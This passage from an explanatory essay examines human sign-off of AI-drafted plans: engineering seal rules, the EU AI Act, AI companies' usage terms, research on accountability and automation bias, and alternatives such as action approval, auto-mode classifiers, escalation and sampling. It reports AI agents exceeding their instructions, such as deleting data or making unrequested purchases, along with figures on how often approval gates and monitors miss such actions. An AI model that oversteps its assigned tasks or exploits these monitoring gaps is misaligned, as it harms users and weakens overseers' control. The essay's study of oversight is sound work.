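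An organisation can also use seeded faults to test a remedy, such as shorter review shifts, by applying it to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and comparing the two groups' detection rates. It would need about 90 seeded plans in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming an improvement in detection from 30% to 50%.

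## Responsibility: what a signature commits people to

Suppose a test with deliberately planted faults shows that a signer catches 30% of faulty plans, and one of the faulty plans the signer approved then injures someone. The employer knew the review was weak, but only the signer's name is on the approval. The signer's responsibility depends on professional rules, the law, and the contract under which the organisation uses the AI system, which differ a good deal in what they require a signer to have done.

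### Sealing an engineering plan

In the United States, state boards license professional engineers, who put a seal on the plans they take responsibility for. An engineer may seal only work they were in *responsible charge* of. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), uses a model law's definition of the term, "the direct control and personal supervision of engineering work".

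NSPE adds that reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them, with no part in the design, does not count. An engineer who first sees an AI-drafted plan when it is finished therefore fails this standard, however carefully they read it. According to the Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects' *July Blog 2025* (2025), Nebraska's rules similarly require engineers to be involved from the conceptual design onwards, to prevent "plan stamping", in which someone arrives at the end of a project and simply applies a seal.

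Other states leave more room for review. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge* section, the engineer may make the engineering decisions or review and approve them before implementation. The engineer must be able to answer questions from a fully competent engineer in the same field, in enough detail to "leave little question" about their own technical knowledge of the work. A Utah law reproduced by Counsel Stack lets an engineer seal another licensed professional's plan after a thorough review and any necessary corrections. An AI system has no licence, so its drafts presumably fall under the stricter provisions for work that the engineer prepared or supervised.

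NSPE's ethics board has applied the idea to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which describes an engineer who used AI tools to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and a set of design plans for the same site. The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

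The board decided that the engineer had kept control of the report but had not been in responsible charge of the plans. It still faulted the report on other grounds, including that the engineer had given the client's data to the AI tool without permission. The board compared the AI to an intern. The engineer should set its guidelines and constraints, challenge its output, and accept a result only after understanding it. An engineer who does this takes part in the design even without drawing any of it, so NSPE's standard is easier to meet than it first appears.

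The board also treated the missed errors as further evidence of a lack of diligence. That did no harm here, because the review was already known to be cursory, but in a real dispute it would often be misleading. Suppose four in five signers are careful and miss 37% of faulty plans, as in the radiotherapy research, while the rest are careless and miss 90%. Careful signers would then account for 62% of the faulty plans that pass, so someone who judged signers only by whether they had missed a fault would usually blame a careful one.

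State boards have mostly fitted AI into their existing rules. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) calls AI a tool and makes engineers responsible for whatever they seal. A 2025 statement from NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, calls for "independent checks" of AI outputs and clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors included the statement in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), with a letter explaining that Idaho has not made the statement law.

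The most demanding guidance is probably the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' 2025 guidelines on using AI. An engineer who meets it, along with the California test, will satisfy most of what the other boards expect. Before sealing a plan that an AI system drafted, that engineer must have:

- been competent in the subject already, without relying on the AI
- verified the data that went into the AI system
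- decided which design criteria apply and which alternatives deserve investigation
- reviewed the work in progress as well as the final version, with the authority to change or reject either
- checked the results independently, and become able to reproduce them without any AI program
- kept records of the inputs, outputs, calculations and checks
- understood the plan well enough to answer another expert's questions about it

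The requirement to reproduce the output will be the hardest to keep as AI planners improve. An engineer might confirm in an afternoon that an unusual roof design is strong enough, yet never have found that design alone. The rule is sensible if the board only wants engineers to be able to repeat the calculations with ordinary software. But if they must be able to produce the same design themselves, the rule excludes the designs for which AI is most useful. California's test suits AI-drafted plans better because it depends on whether the engineer understands the plan. The test would be stronger if engineers were also asked what would make the plan fail, since they could learn the reasons in its favour from the AI's explanation.

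Responsible charge also conflicts with the advice to choose a signer who had no part in the draft, because an engineer who directed the work is in effect one of its authors. The seal shows who is responsible for the plan, so an organisation that also wants an independent check needs a second person to do it.

States differ on what the engineer is responsible for. The Alabama Administrative Code includes "legal responsibility for" the work in its definition of responsible charge. California's regulation excludes financial liability from the term, so a seal there identifies who made or approved the engineering decisions but doesn't by itself determine who pays if those decisions were wrong.

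### The EU's rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the organisations that supply and use high-risk AI systems. It doesn't generally require anyone to sign a plan. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

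- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". That covers most of what a good signer needs. The article does not mention time, although "support" could reasonably include it.

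None of this applies yet. The rules for many high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amending law itself, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance.

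Many AI-drafted plans will stay outside Article 14 even then. Radiotherapy planning software will probably be covered, as a medical device. A script that deletes shopping baskets almost certainly won't be, and the Act exempts purely military systems. Tools for planning work on power grids or water supplies are high-risk if they serve as safety components. According to the amending law's introduction, that depends on the supplier's intended purpose, and systems meant only to assist users, automate work or make a service more efficient don't count. A tool for scheduling grid maintenance might therefore escape the rules if its supplier describes it as an efficiency product, even though a bad schedule could cause a blackout.

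Article 14 comes closest to requiring sign-off in one narrow area, the remote identification of people from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under the law.

Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection. Training in how to evaluate AI output did not stop the physicians in Pakistan from following some of the errors planted in ChatGPT's output. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on suppliers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. The amending law has meanwhile relaxed a related duty, so that organisations no longer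 have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI and must only take measures to support their learning.

### What the AI companies' terms require

AI companies' own rules already apply to their customers. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a qualified person "must meaningfully review" each recommendation to or about an individual in areas such as medicine, law, credit and employment before anyone relies on it, and must have authority to change it. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, plus a licence where the law requires one, and "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result. This version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

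A radiotherapy plan clearly falls under this rule, because the policy lists creating a treatment plan. The list covers only advice and decisions about individuals, so the rule does not apply to designing a bridge, even though a design mistake there could kill more people.

Separate rules apply when Claude controls equipment that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it, and something independent of the model must enforce limits on its speed, force or dose. These rules do not apply to "plans, code, toolpaths, waypoints, or commands" that a qualified person reviews before the equipment carries them out.

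Under Anthropic's rules, sign-off can replace live supervision. If an engineer approves a delivery robot's route in the morning, the policy would not require anyone to watch the robot in the afternoon, though the law might. The engineer cannot account for a pavement that workers dig up at noon, and will also miss some faults that were there from the start. It would be safer to require independent limits on the equipment whether or not someone has reviewed the plan, because they work even when the reviewer was wrong.

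OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, prohibit automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include critical infrastructure, medicine and the safety components of products, so this rule covers more technical plans than Anthropic's list does. It doesn't require the reviewer to be qualified. A separate rule prohibits building or offering tools that give tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement", but the policy doesn't define "appropriate".

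An earlier version applied that rule to anyone who used OpenAI's services for such advice. In *ChatGPT gave you bad medical advice?*, Muldowney and Bender answered the title's question with "That's on you". Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* described such terms as a way to shift liability to users. The current wording is fairer to someone who only asks a chatbot about a rash, because it is aimed at the people who build and offer the tools.

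Neither company requires customers to keep evidence that a review took place.

| Source | Who has to comply | Evidence of review required |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | The engineer | Records of inputs, outputs, calculations and validation |
| California Code of Regulations | The engineer | The ability to answer another engineer's questions |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Mainly the supplier and the organisation using the system | The system's automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
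| Anthropic | The customer | None |
| OpenAI | The customer | None |

Both companies can cut off customers who break the rules, and both monitor how people use their models. But an AI company can usually see only what its model wrote, and has no way to know whether a doctor later spent an hour reviewing it or approved it unread. Anthropic is right to want experts to review outputs "meaningfully", but without records it could hardly tell a meaningful review from one like Cigna's. Asking for the reviewer's name, the version reviewed and a short note of what they checked would be a small burden on customers, although a determined customer could still fake these records.

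The terms also bind the customer, which is often a company, while the reviewer may be an employee who has never read them. If a plan injures someone outside the contract, a court would not have to accept Anthropic's statement that the reviewer is responsible.

### Blame without control

Critics think these arrangements often make the wrong person responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash and protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the technology and the company behind it, because the blame falls on the nearest person, who may have had little control over what happened.

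One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators failed to realise that a valve had stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They made mistakes partly because of a display that somebody else had designed.

Plan sign-off can easily have the same effect. The physicists who reviewed radiotherapy plans without seeing the original request form would have signed for margins that someone else had entered incorrectly.

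Ben Green makes a related argument about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argues that requiring oversight then does harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and lets both the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they show that it suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then be able to review that justification.

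The radiotherapy studies are evidence that expert review can work, at least for some faults. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far when it says of human oversight that there is "no evidence that it actually works". But Green's proposal doesn't depend on oversight always failing. It would require the organisation to show that its own reviewers catch enough faults, and for plans, seeding could provide the figures.

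Defenders of sign-off reply that a named signer has a reason to be careful and the standing to say no. The second claim is persuasive where the law backs it. If a project needs an engineer's seal, a manager who wants to go ahead has to satisfy the engineer or find another one willing to risk a licence. A software engineer whose approval is required only by company policy is in a much weaker position, because the company can change the policy.

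### Whether accountability makes people more careful

Psychologists have tested the first half of the reply, which is a claim about behaviour. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Students who expected to have to justify their accuracy or their overall performance afterwards missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Making students accountable for their speed or for how well they kept on course had no such benefit.

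This supports the defenders, provided that employers hold signers accountable for how many faults they catch, and not only for how quickly they approve plans.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar test with airline pilots (*Automation Bias*, 1998) and found that telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they were told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but that may only mean that careful pilots also tend to feel responsible. The sample was small, and pilots already know that their passengers' lives depend on them, so the prospect of an interview after a simulation may have added little. A signature line on a form could likewise add little for an experienced physicist.

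A signer's judgment also depends on whom they have to satisfy. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews decades of experiments. People thought more self-critically when they knew in advance that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know and who cared about how they reached the decision. When they knew what the audience wanted, they tended to agree with it, and when they had already committed themselves, they tended to defend what they had done. A signer whose manager plainly wants the plan approved may therefore tend to approve it, and one who has to explain an approval only after an accident may tend to defend it.

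Newer work on liability suggests that fear of blame can push people towards the AI's answer. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no comparable protection. Mock jurors in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had found it than if the AI had missed it too.

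The participants were members of the public reading short descriptions, while a real jury would hear experts from both sides. Still, a signer who expects to be judged this way has a reason to go along with an ordinary-looking plan, because a mistake is safer for them if they agreed with the AI than if they overruled it.

A simple model shows how the incentives combine. Let *s* be the chance, in the signer's own view, that the plan is faulty, *v* the chance that a fault would come to light and lead back to the signer, *B* the cost to the signer of being blamed, and *R* the cost to the signer of refusing, such as an argument with a manager. A signer who thinks only of these costs refuses when

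*svB* > *R*

Suppose *B* is 100, *v* is one half, and *R* is 2. The signer refuses any plan that seems more than 4% likely to be faulty. If a hostile manager raises *R* to 20, the threshold rises to 40%. Doubling the blame would lower it to 20%, and so would halving *R*. Making refusal easier is usually the better choice, because heavier blame also gives people a reason to hide mistakes and avoid the job. But a signer who can refuse without consequence may reject many sound plans.

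Real signers also care about patients and colleagues, and no incentive helps them catch a fault they cannot see. On balance, the experiments support holding signers accountable for how they review, with someone who understands the work and has no stake in approval judging the review. The experiments give much less support to the idea that signing a plan makes the signer careful.

### When it is fair to hold the signer responsible

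It is fair to blame a signer for a harmful plan if all of the following are true:

- A competent reviewer could have found the fault with the information and time that the signer had.
- The signer could have refused without being punished for it.
- The people or machines that carried out the plan used the version the signer approved, under the conditions it specified.
- The signer knew what the signature covered, including which checks other people had done.
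- The signer skipped a check they had agreed to do, did it carelessly, or approved the plan despite noticing the fault.

Hindsight makes the first condition hard to judge, because a fault looks obvious once it has hurt someone. The organisation can give the same plan, mixed with others, to ten qualified colleagues who don't know what happened, with the same material and time that the signer had. If nine of them find the fault, the signer should have to explain missing it. If only two do, the review procedure failed, and punishing the signer will not improve it. In the study of wrong margins, two of the five physicists did not comment on margins, so a clinic that dismissed one such physicist could easily hire another who would make the same omission.

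A signer who knowingly accepted a risk has not necessarily made a mistake if the harm occurs. For example, a plan might state a 2% chance of losing some data, and a signer with the authority to accept that risk might approve it. If the data is then lost, the signer should be able to explain the decision.

Employers owe signers the conditions for a good review, which are roughly those in Article 26 plus enough time. They should also measure how many faults the review catches and act on the result. Even a signer as good as the physicists in the radiotherapy research will approve some faulty plans. An employer that knows this, or could find it out, and chooses to go ahead should expect to compensate the people those plans harm, whether or not the signer did anything wrong. Employers are already generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, and a signature does not change that.

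Developers know things about their systems that no signer can learn from a single plan. They should tell customers which kinds of error the planner tends to make, how often, and which of these a reviewer is unlikely to notice. They should also say when a new version changes any of this, since a signer may have learned to look for the old model's errors. NSPE would go further and hold people who develop or deploy AI that directly affects public safety to the same standards as licensed engineers. That would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, whose developer may not know that someone is using it to design a bridge. Those standards are much more reasonable for a product sold for planning radiotherapy, whose maker can insert errors deliberately, measure what reviewers miss, and redesign the software so that the worst errors are harder to make.

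## Comparing plan sign-off with other forms of oversight

When reviewers tend to miss an error in a finished plan, the developer can redesign the software, or the organisation can have people review the work at a different point. They could approve each action, watch the work and stop it if necessary, or inspect a sample afterwards. They could also write the plan themselves and have an AI system check it. People see different things and spend different amounts of time under each arrangement, so the arrangements suit different faults.

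### Approving each action

Under *action-level approval*, the AI system pauses before each step until a person allows it. A coding agent, for example, shows the command it is about to run. Unlike an expert who signed off on the plan beforehand, this person sees the actual command under current conditions, and so has a chance to stop a departure from the plan or a step that is no longer safe.

A person who sees one step at a time may not notice how the steps combine. Deleting an old backup can be harmless, and so can overwriting the original file, but doing both loses the data. A signer who sees the whole plan could spot the problem.

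The prompts also tend to contain little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. User review contributed to the incident in 105 of the 290 reports the paper examined. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do (some reports involved both).

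Approving every step takes so much attention that many people don't do it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), only 30.8% of the software practitioners surveyed reviewed changes step by step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to report approving code they did not fully understand.

### Anthropic's comparison

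In August 2026, Anthropic published evidence on how well people review single actions, as it replaced action-level approval with *auto mode* as the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, software reviews the agent's actions and seldom interrupts the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

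Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. By Anthropic's counts, the testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
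| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Their errors were therefore correlated with the software's, and having a tester also review every command would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

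Anthropic reports that, in real use, customers rejected 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

The company then examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

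### What the figures support

The testers were not working on their own projects. A command that wipes a folder is less alarming when the folder belongs to a research vendor, and developers at work would know better which database their customers rely on. Developers might therefore refuse more dangerous commands in their own systems, but they would have to refuse them more than six times as often as the testers did to match the software. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 prompts before the dangerous one may also have been those who clicked fastest.

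Anthropic sells the product and designed the test. It also benefits if customers let the agent run for longer, and it advertises in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions. A clearly dangerous command is a fairly easy test for software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test using deliberately ambiguous requests, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. The blogger Willison points out that even in the August experiment, 11% of the dangerous commands would have got through.

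The flagged sessions are weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. People who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

The gap between the 3% rejection rate for single commands and the 39% rate for plans is the most relevant result for plan sign-off and also the hardest to interpret. People may reject a plan because they prefer a different software library or have changed their mind about the task, so the 39% does not measure how often people catch errors. A plan also contains more to object to than a single command. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps. The gap could therefore exist even if people read plans no more carefully than single commands.

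The experiment therefore provides fairly strong evidence that clicking through prompts for unfamiliar commands gives people little protection. The rejection rates suggest that people do engage with plans, but nobody in the study tested whether they find faults in them. The vendor could easily test that by inserting a dangerous step into a plan and asking similar testers to approve it.

Anthropic still advises customers to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Its data suggests that clicking through the usual approval prompts is a poor way to do this. A reviewer would probably do better with a written plan that lists prohibited steps and describes each command's effect in plain language.

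### Automated approval with escalation

Auto mode is a form of automated approval with escalation, in which software decides most cases and refers the rest to a person. In the earlier version, as Anthropic describes it, Claude could read files and edit those inside the project without further checks. A fast filter examined other actions and stopped any that seemed suspicious, including 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check then reviewed the stopped actions, which reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

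When the software blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. It asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so the user sees very few actions, and sees them late. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code now start in auto mode on every subscription plan.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change without mentioning that this could overwrite the shared history. It would be worth testing whether a signed plan helps, because the software could then compare each action with a list of what the signer allowed and prohibited.

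Escalation is useful only if the person decides the escalated cases well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond its assigned tasks.

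| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Average time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| Software approves some actions and refers the rest | 10 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| Follow rules that the person set in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

The software referred all seven unrequested actions for approval, but people approved them 46% of the time. Some of these approvals were reasonable. For example, most people allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight.

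Yan's participants stopped far more than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because the prompts described each action in plain language and unrequested actions were common. The rules did worst because people chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules they set and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. A plan's approval record avoids this problem if it prohibits the dangerous steps outright.

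Referring more cases to a reviewer can also make people less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that software should limit how much it sends to a reviewer who gets tired. The rates from Anthropic's testers illustrate this. Suppose a cautious check refers 95% of dangerous actions, but also so many harmless ones that the reviewer catches only 5% of the dangerous actions they see. The reviewer then stops fewer than 5% of all dangerous actions. If the check instead refers only 60% of dangerous actions, and a fresh reviewer catches 17% of those, about 10% of the total are stopped. Both results are poor, so software should block the most clearly dangerous actions without asking a reviewer.

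### Watching the work and stopping it

A supervisor who can stop the work watches it as it happens and intervenes only when something looks wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent with a "watch mode" that required active human supervision on sensitive sites such as email.

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to move towards this arrangement. Anthropic data in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* shows that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to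 intervening when something goes wrong.

Supervision suits faults that develop slowly and are visible on the screen, such as an agent filling in the wrong form. It can't stop a command that deletes a database in a second. The supervisor also has to watch for as long as the agent works, which might be three hours for a job whose plan takes half an hour to review.

Even an attentive supervisor may watch the wrong thing. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs. Having to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page increased their mental load and made them less aware of the manipulation.

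In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four oversight strategies with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they became visible. Planning and supervision therefore seem to help in different ways, and approving a plan does not remove the need to watch for problems.

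Pausing at a few chosen points takes less attention than constant supervision. In a controlled experiment with 48 participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that intermediate confirmations cut task completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants strongly preferred them. Catching a mistake early presumably keeps the agent from building later steps on it.

### Sampling afterwards

If mistakes are minor or easy to reverse, people can let the work go ahead and inspect a random sample later. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests recording low-risk steps and checking them afterwards, and requiring a preview or approval for high-impact ones. Someone reviewing afterwards can see what happened and take time over it. People could not carefully review each of the 6,000 plans an hour from one DASH-2 vendor.

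Sampling measures how good the work is but protects few individual cases. A reviewer who inspects one item in 20 and catches 63% of the faults in those items will find about 3% of all faults. Sampling is most useful for finding repeated errors, which the organisation can then fix everywhere.

Staff at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, reviewed 100 random cases of output from an AI tool that comments on clinicians' decisions (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). One case had too little documentation to judge, and none of the other 99 contained harmful advice. That was a reasonable basis for continuing the trial, but the true rate of harmful advice could still have been as high as 3%, or 18 harmful comments a day if the tool was used 600 times a day.

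A reviewer who sees only the written record may also misjudge the work. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied health workers at two clinics in Nigeria who drafted care plans and then revised them after AI feedback. Academic doctors who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors at the clinics, who had examined the same patients, saw little or no improvement. Neither group knew which version had used AI. When plans are sampled for review, it is therefore worth comparing some of them with their results or with a fresh examination.

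### Planning together

In joint planning, the expert and the AI system develop the plan together. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who draft plans with agents, refine their instructions over several rounds, or supply part of the solution. The expert sees choices while they are still easy to change and can add information that the AI system lacks. Joint planning works well when a goal is mistaken, facts are missing, or a choice depends on preference. In the study of manipulative websites, for example, people were frustrated when the agent chose between valid options without consulting them.

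Helping to shape a plan takes the expert's time and some of their independence. Someone else therefore still needs to check the result, especially as people's edits often spoiled sound plans in the experiment by He and colleagues.

### People plan and AI checks

The roles can also be reversed, with a person writing the plan and an AI system checking it for mistakes, as with Penda's tool. Clinicians record a diagnosis and treatment, and the tool shows a green, yellow or red signal. They must acknowledge a red alert but can then continue without changing anything.

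Korom and colleagues compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't, across 39,849 patient visits. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis, and made GPT-4o, the model the tool uses.

A later randomised trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool. It analysed 9,347 patients treated by 103 clinicians in 2025. The notes and recorded treatment plans were better with the tool, but treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with it and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by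 23%, with a margin of error from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. So few treatments failed in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

The check cost only about four US cents per patient, and half the consultations in each group took no more than 11 minutes. The main difficulty was that clinicians often did not fully follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. The experts considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

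Health workers in Nigeria were also poor at choosing which AI advice to follow. Abaluck and colleagues found that they followed about a third of the AI's 3.75 recommendations per patient, and did only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that would bring their plans closer to the doctor's.

When people write the plans and an AI system checks them, the system is well suited to catching slips, omissions and departures from written guidance, and it doesn't get tired. Writing the plans also keeps people in practice. But the organisation gives up whatever advantage the AI system has as a planner, and the system can't detect a symptom that nobody recorded.

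### Deferring only the uncertain cases

People and AI systems make different mistakes, so in principle a combination could outperform both. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

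When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In an experiment with the same design that used photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

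These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the AI systems were much weaker than today's, but the result is a warning for sign-off when the planner is stronger than the signer. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Signers can avoid some of the loss by sending plans back instead of rewriting them.

One alternative is *deferral*, in which the AI system decides the cases it is confident about and leaves the uncertain ones to people. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested it on questions about general knowledge, long documents, deception and other subjects. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the majority answer from the human participants. Deferral raised accuracy to 69.3%, only 0.4 percentage points above the AI alone.

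The gain was small partly because the AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions. Perfect deferral could therefore have reached about 78% accuracy. But the AI's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, so that confidence was a poor guide to which questions people should answer.

The participants were members of the public. Experts with information that the AI lacked could add much more, but they would still see only the cases that the system flagged as uncertain. Deferral takes little of their time and suits ambiguous instructions and unusual cases, as long as the system flags them. It misses confident mistakes, such as a route over loose sand that looks firm in every image the system has.

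### When software can prove that a plan is correct

For some work, software can establish correctness completely. A proof checker verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. If it accepts the proof, the mathematician doesn't need to read it, no matter who wrote it or how long it is. They only need to make sure that the statement it proves is the one they meant.

That task can still go wrong. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of names and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name and returns an empty list meets this specification. The expert has to notice that the output must also contain the same names as the input.

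The same is true of the parts of a plan that software can calculate. Software can prove that a rover's route avoids every marked hazard, but not that every hazard was marked. The radiotherapy plans with wrong margins met their dose goals, but for the wrong target. Where calculation covers most of a plan, the signer's time is best spent checking the goal, the limits and the facts used to set them.

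### Choosing an arrangement

| Arrangement | What the person sees, and when | Main cost | Suits | Often misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan sign-off | The whole plan, before work starts | Expert time and delay | Steps that conflict, wrong goals, severe and irreversible harm | Later departures and changes in conditions |
| Action-level approval | One step, just before it happens | Constant interruptions | A few critical steps with clear effects | Harm from a combination of steps; anything after many prompts |
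| Automated approval with escalation | The few actions that software refers | Building and testing the check | Frequent actions with recognisable dangers | Ambiguous permission |
| Supervision with a power to stop | The work as it happens | Attention for the whole job | Slow, visible faults | Fast or hidden harm |
| Sampling afterwards | A random selection of finished work | Little time, but some harm has already happened | Common, reversible faults | Rare faults |
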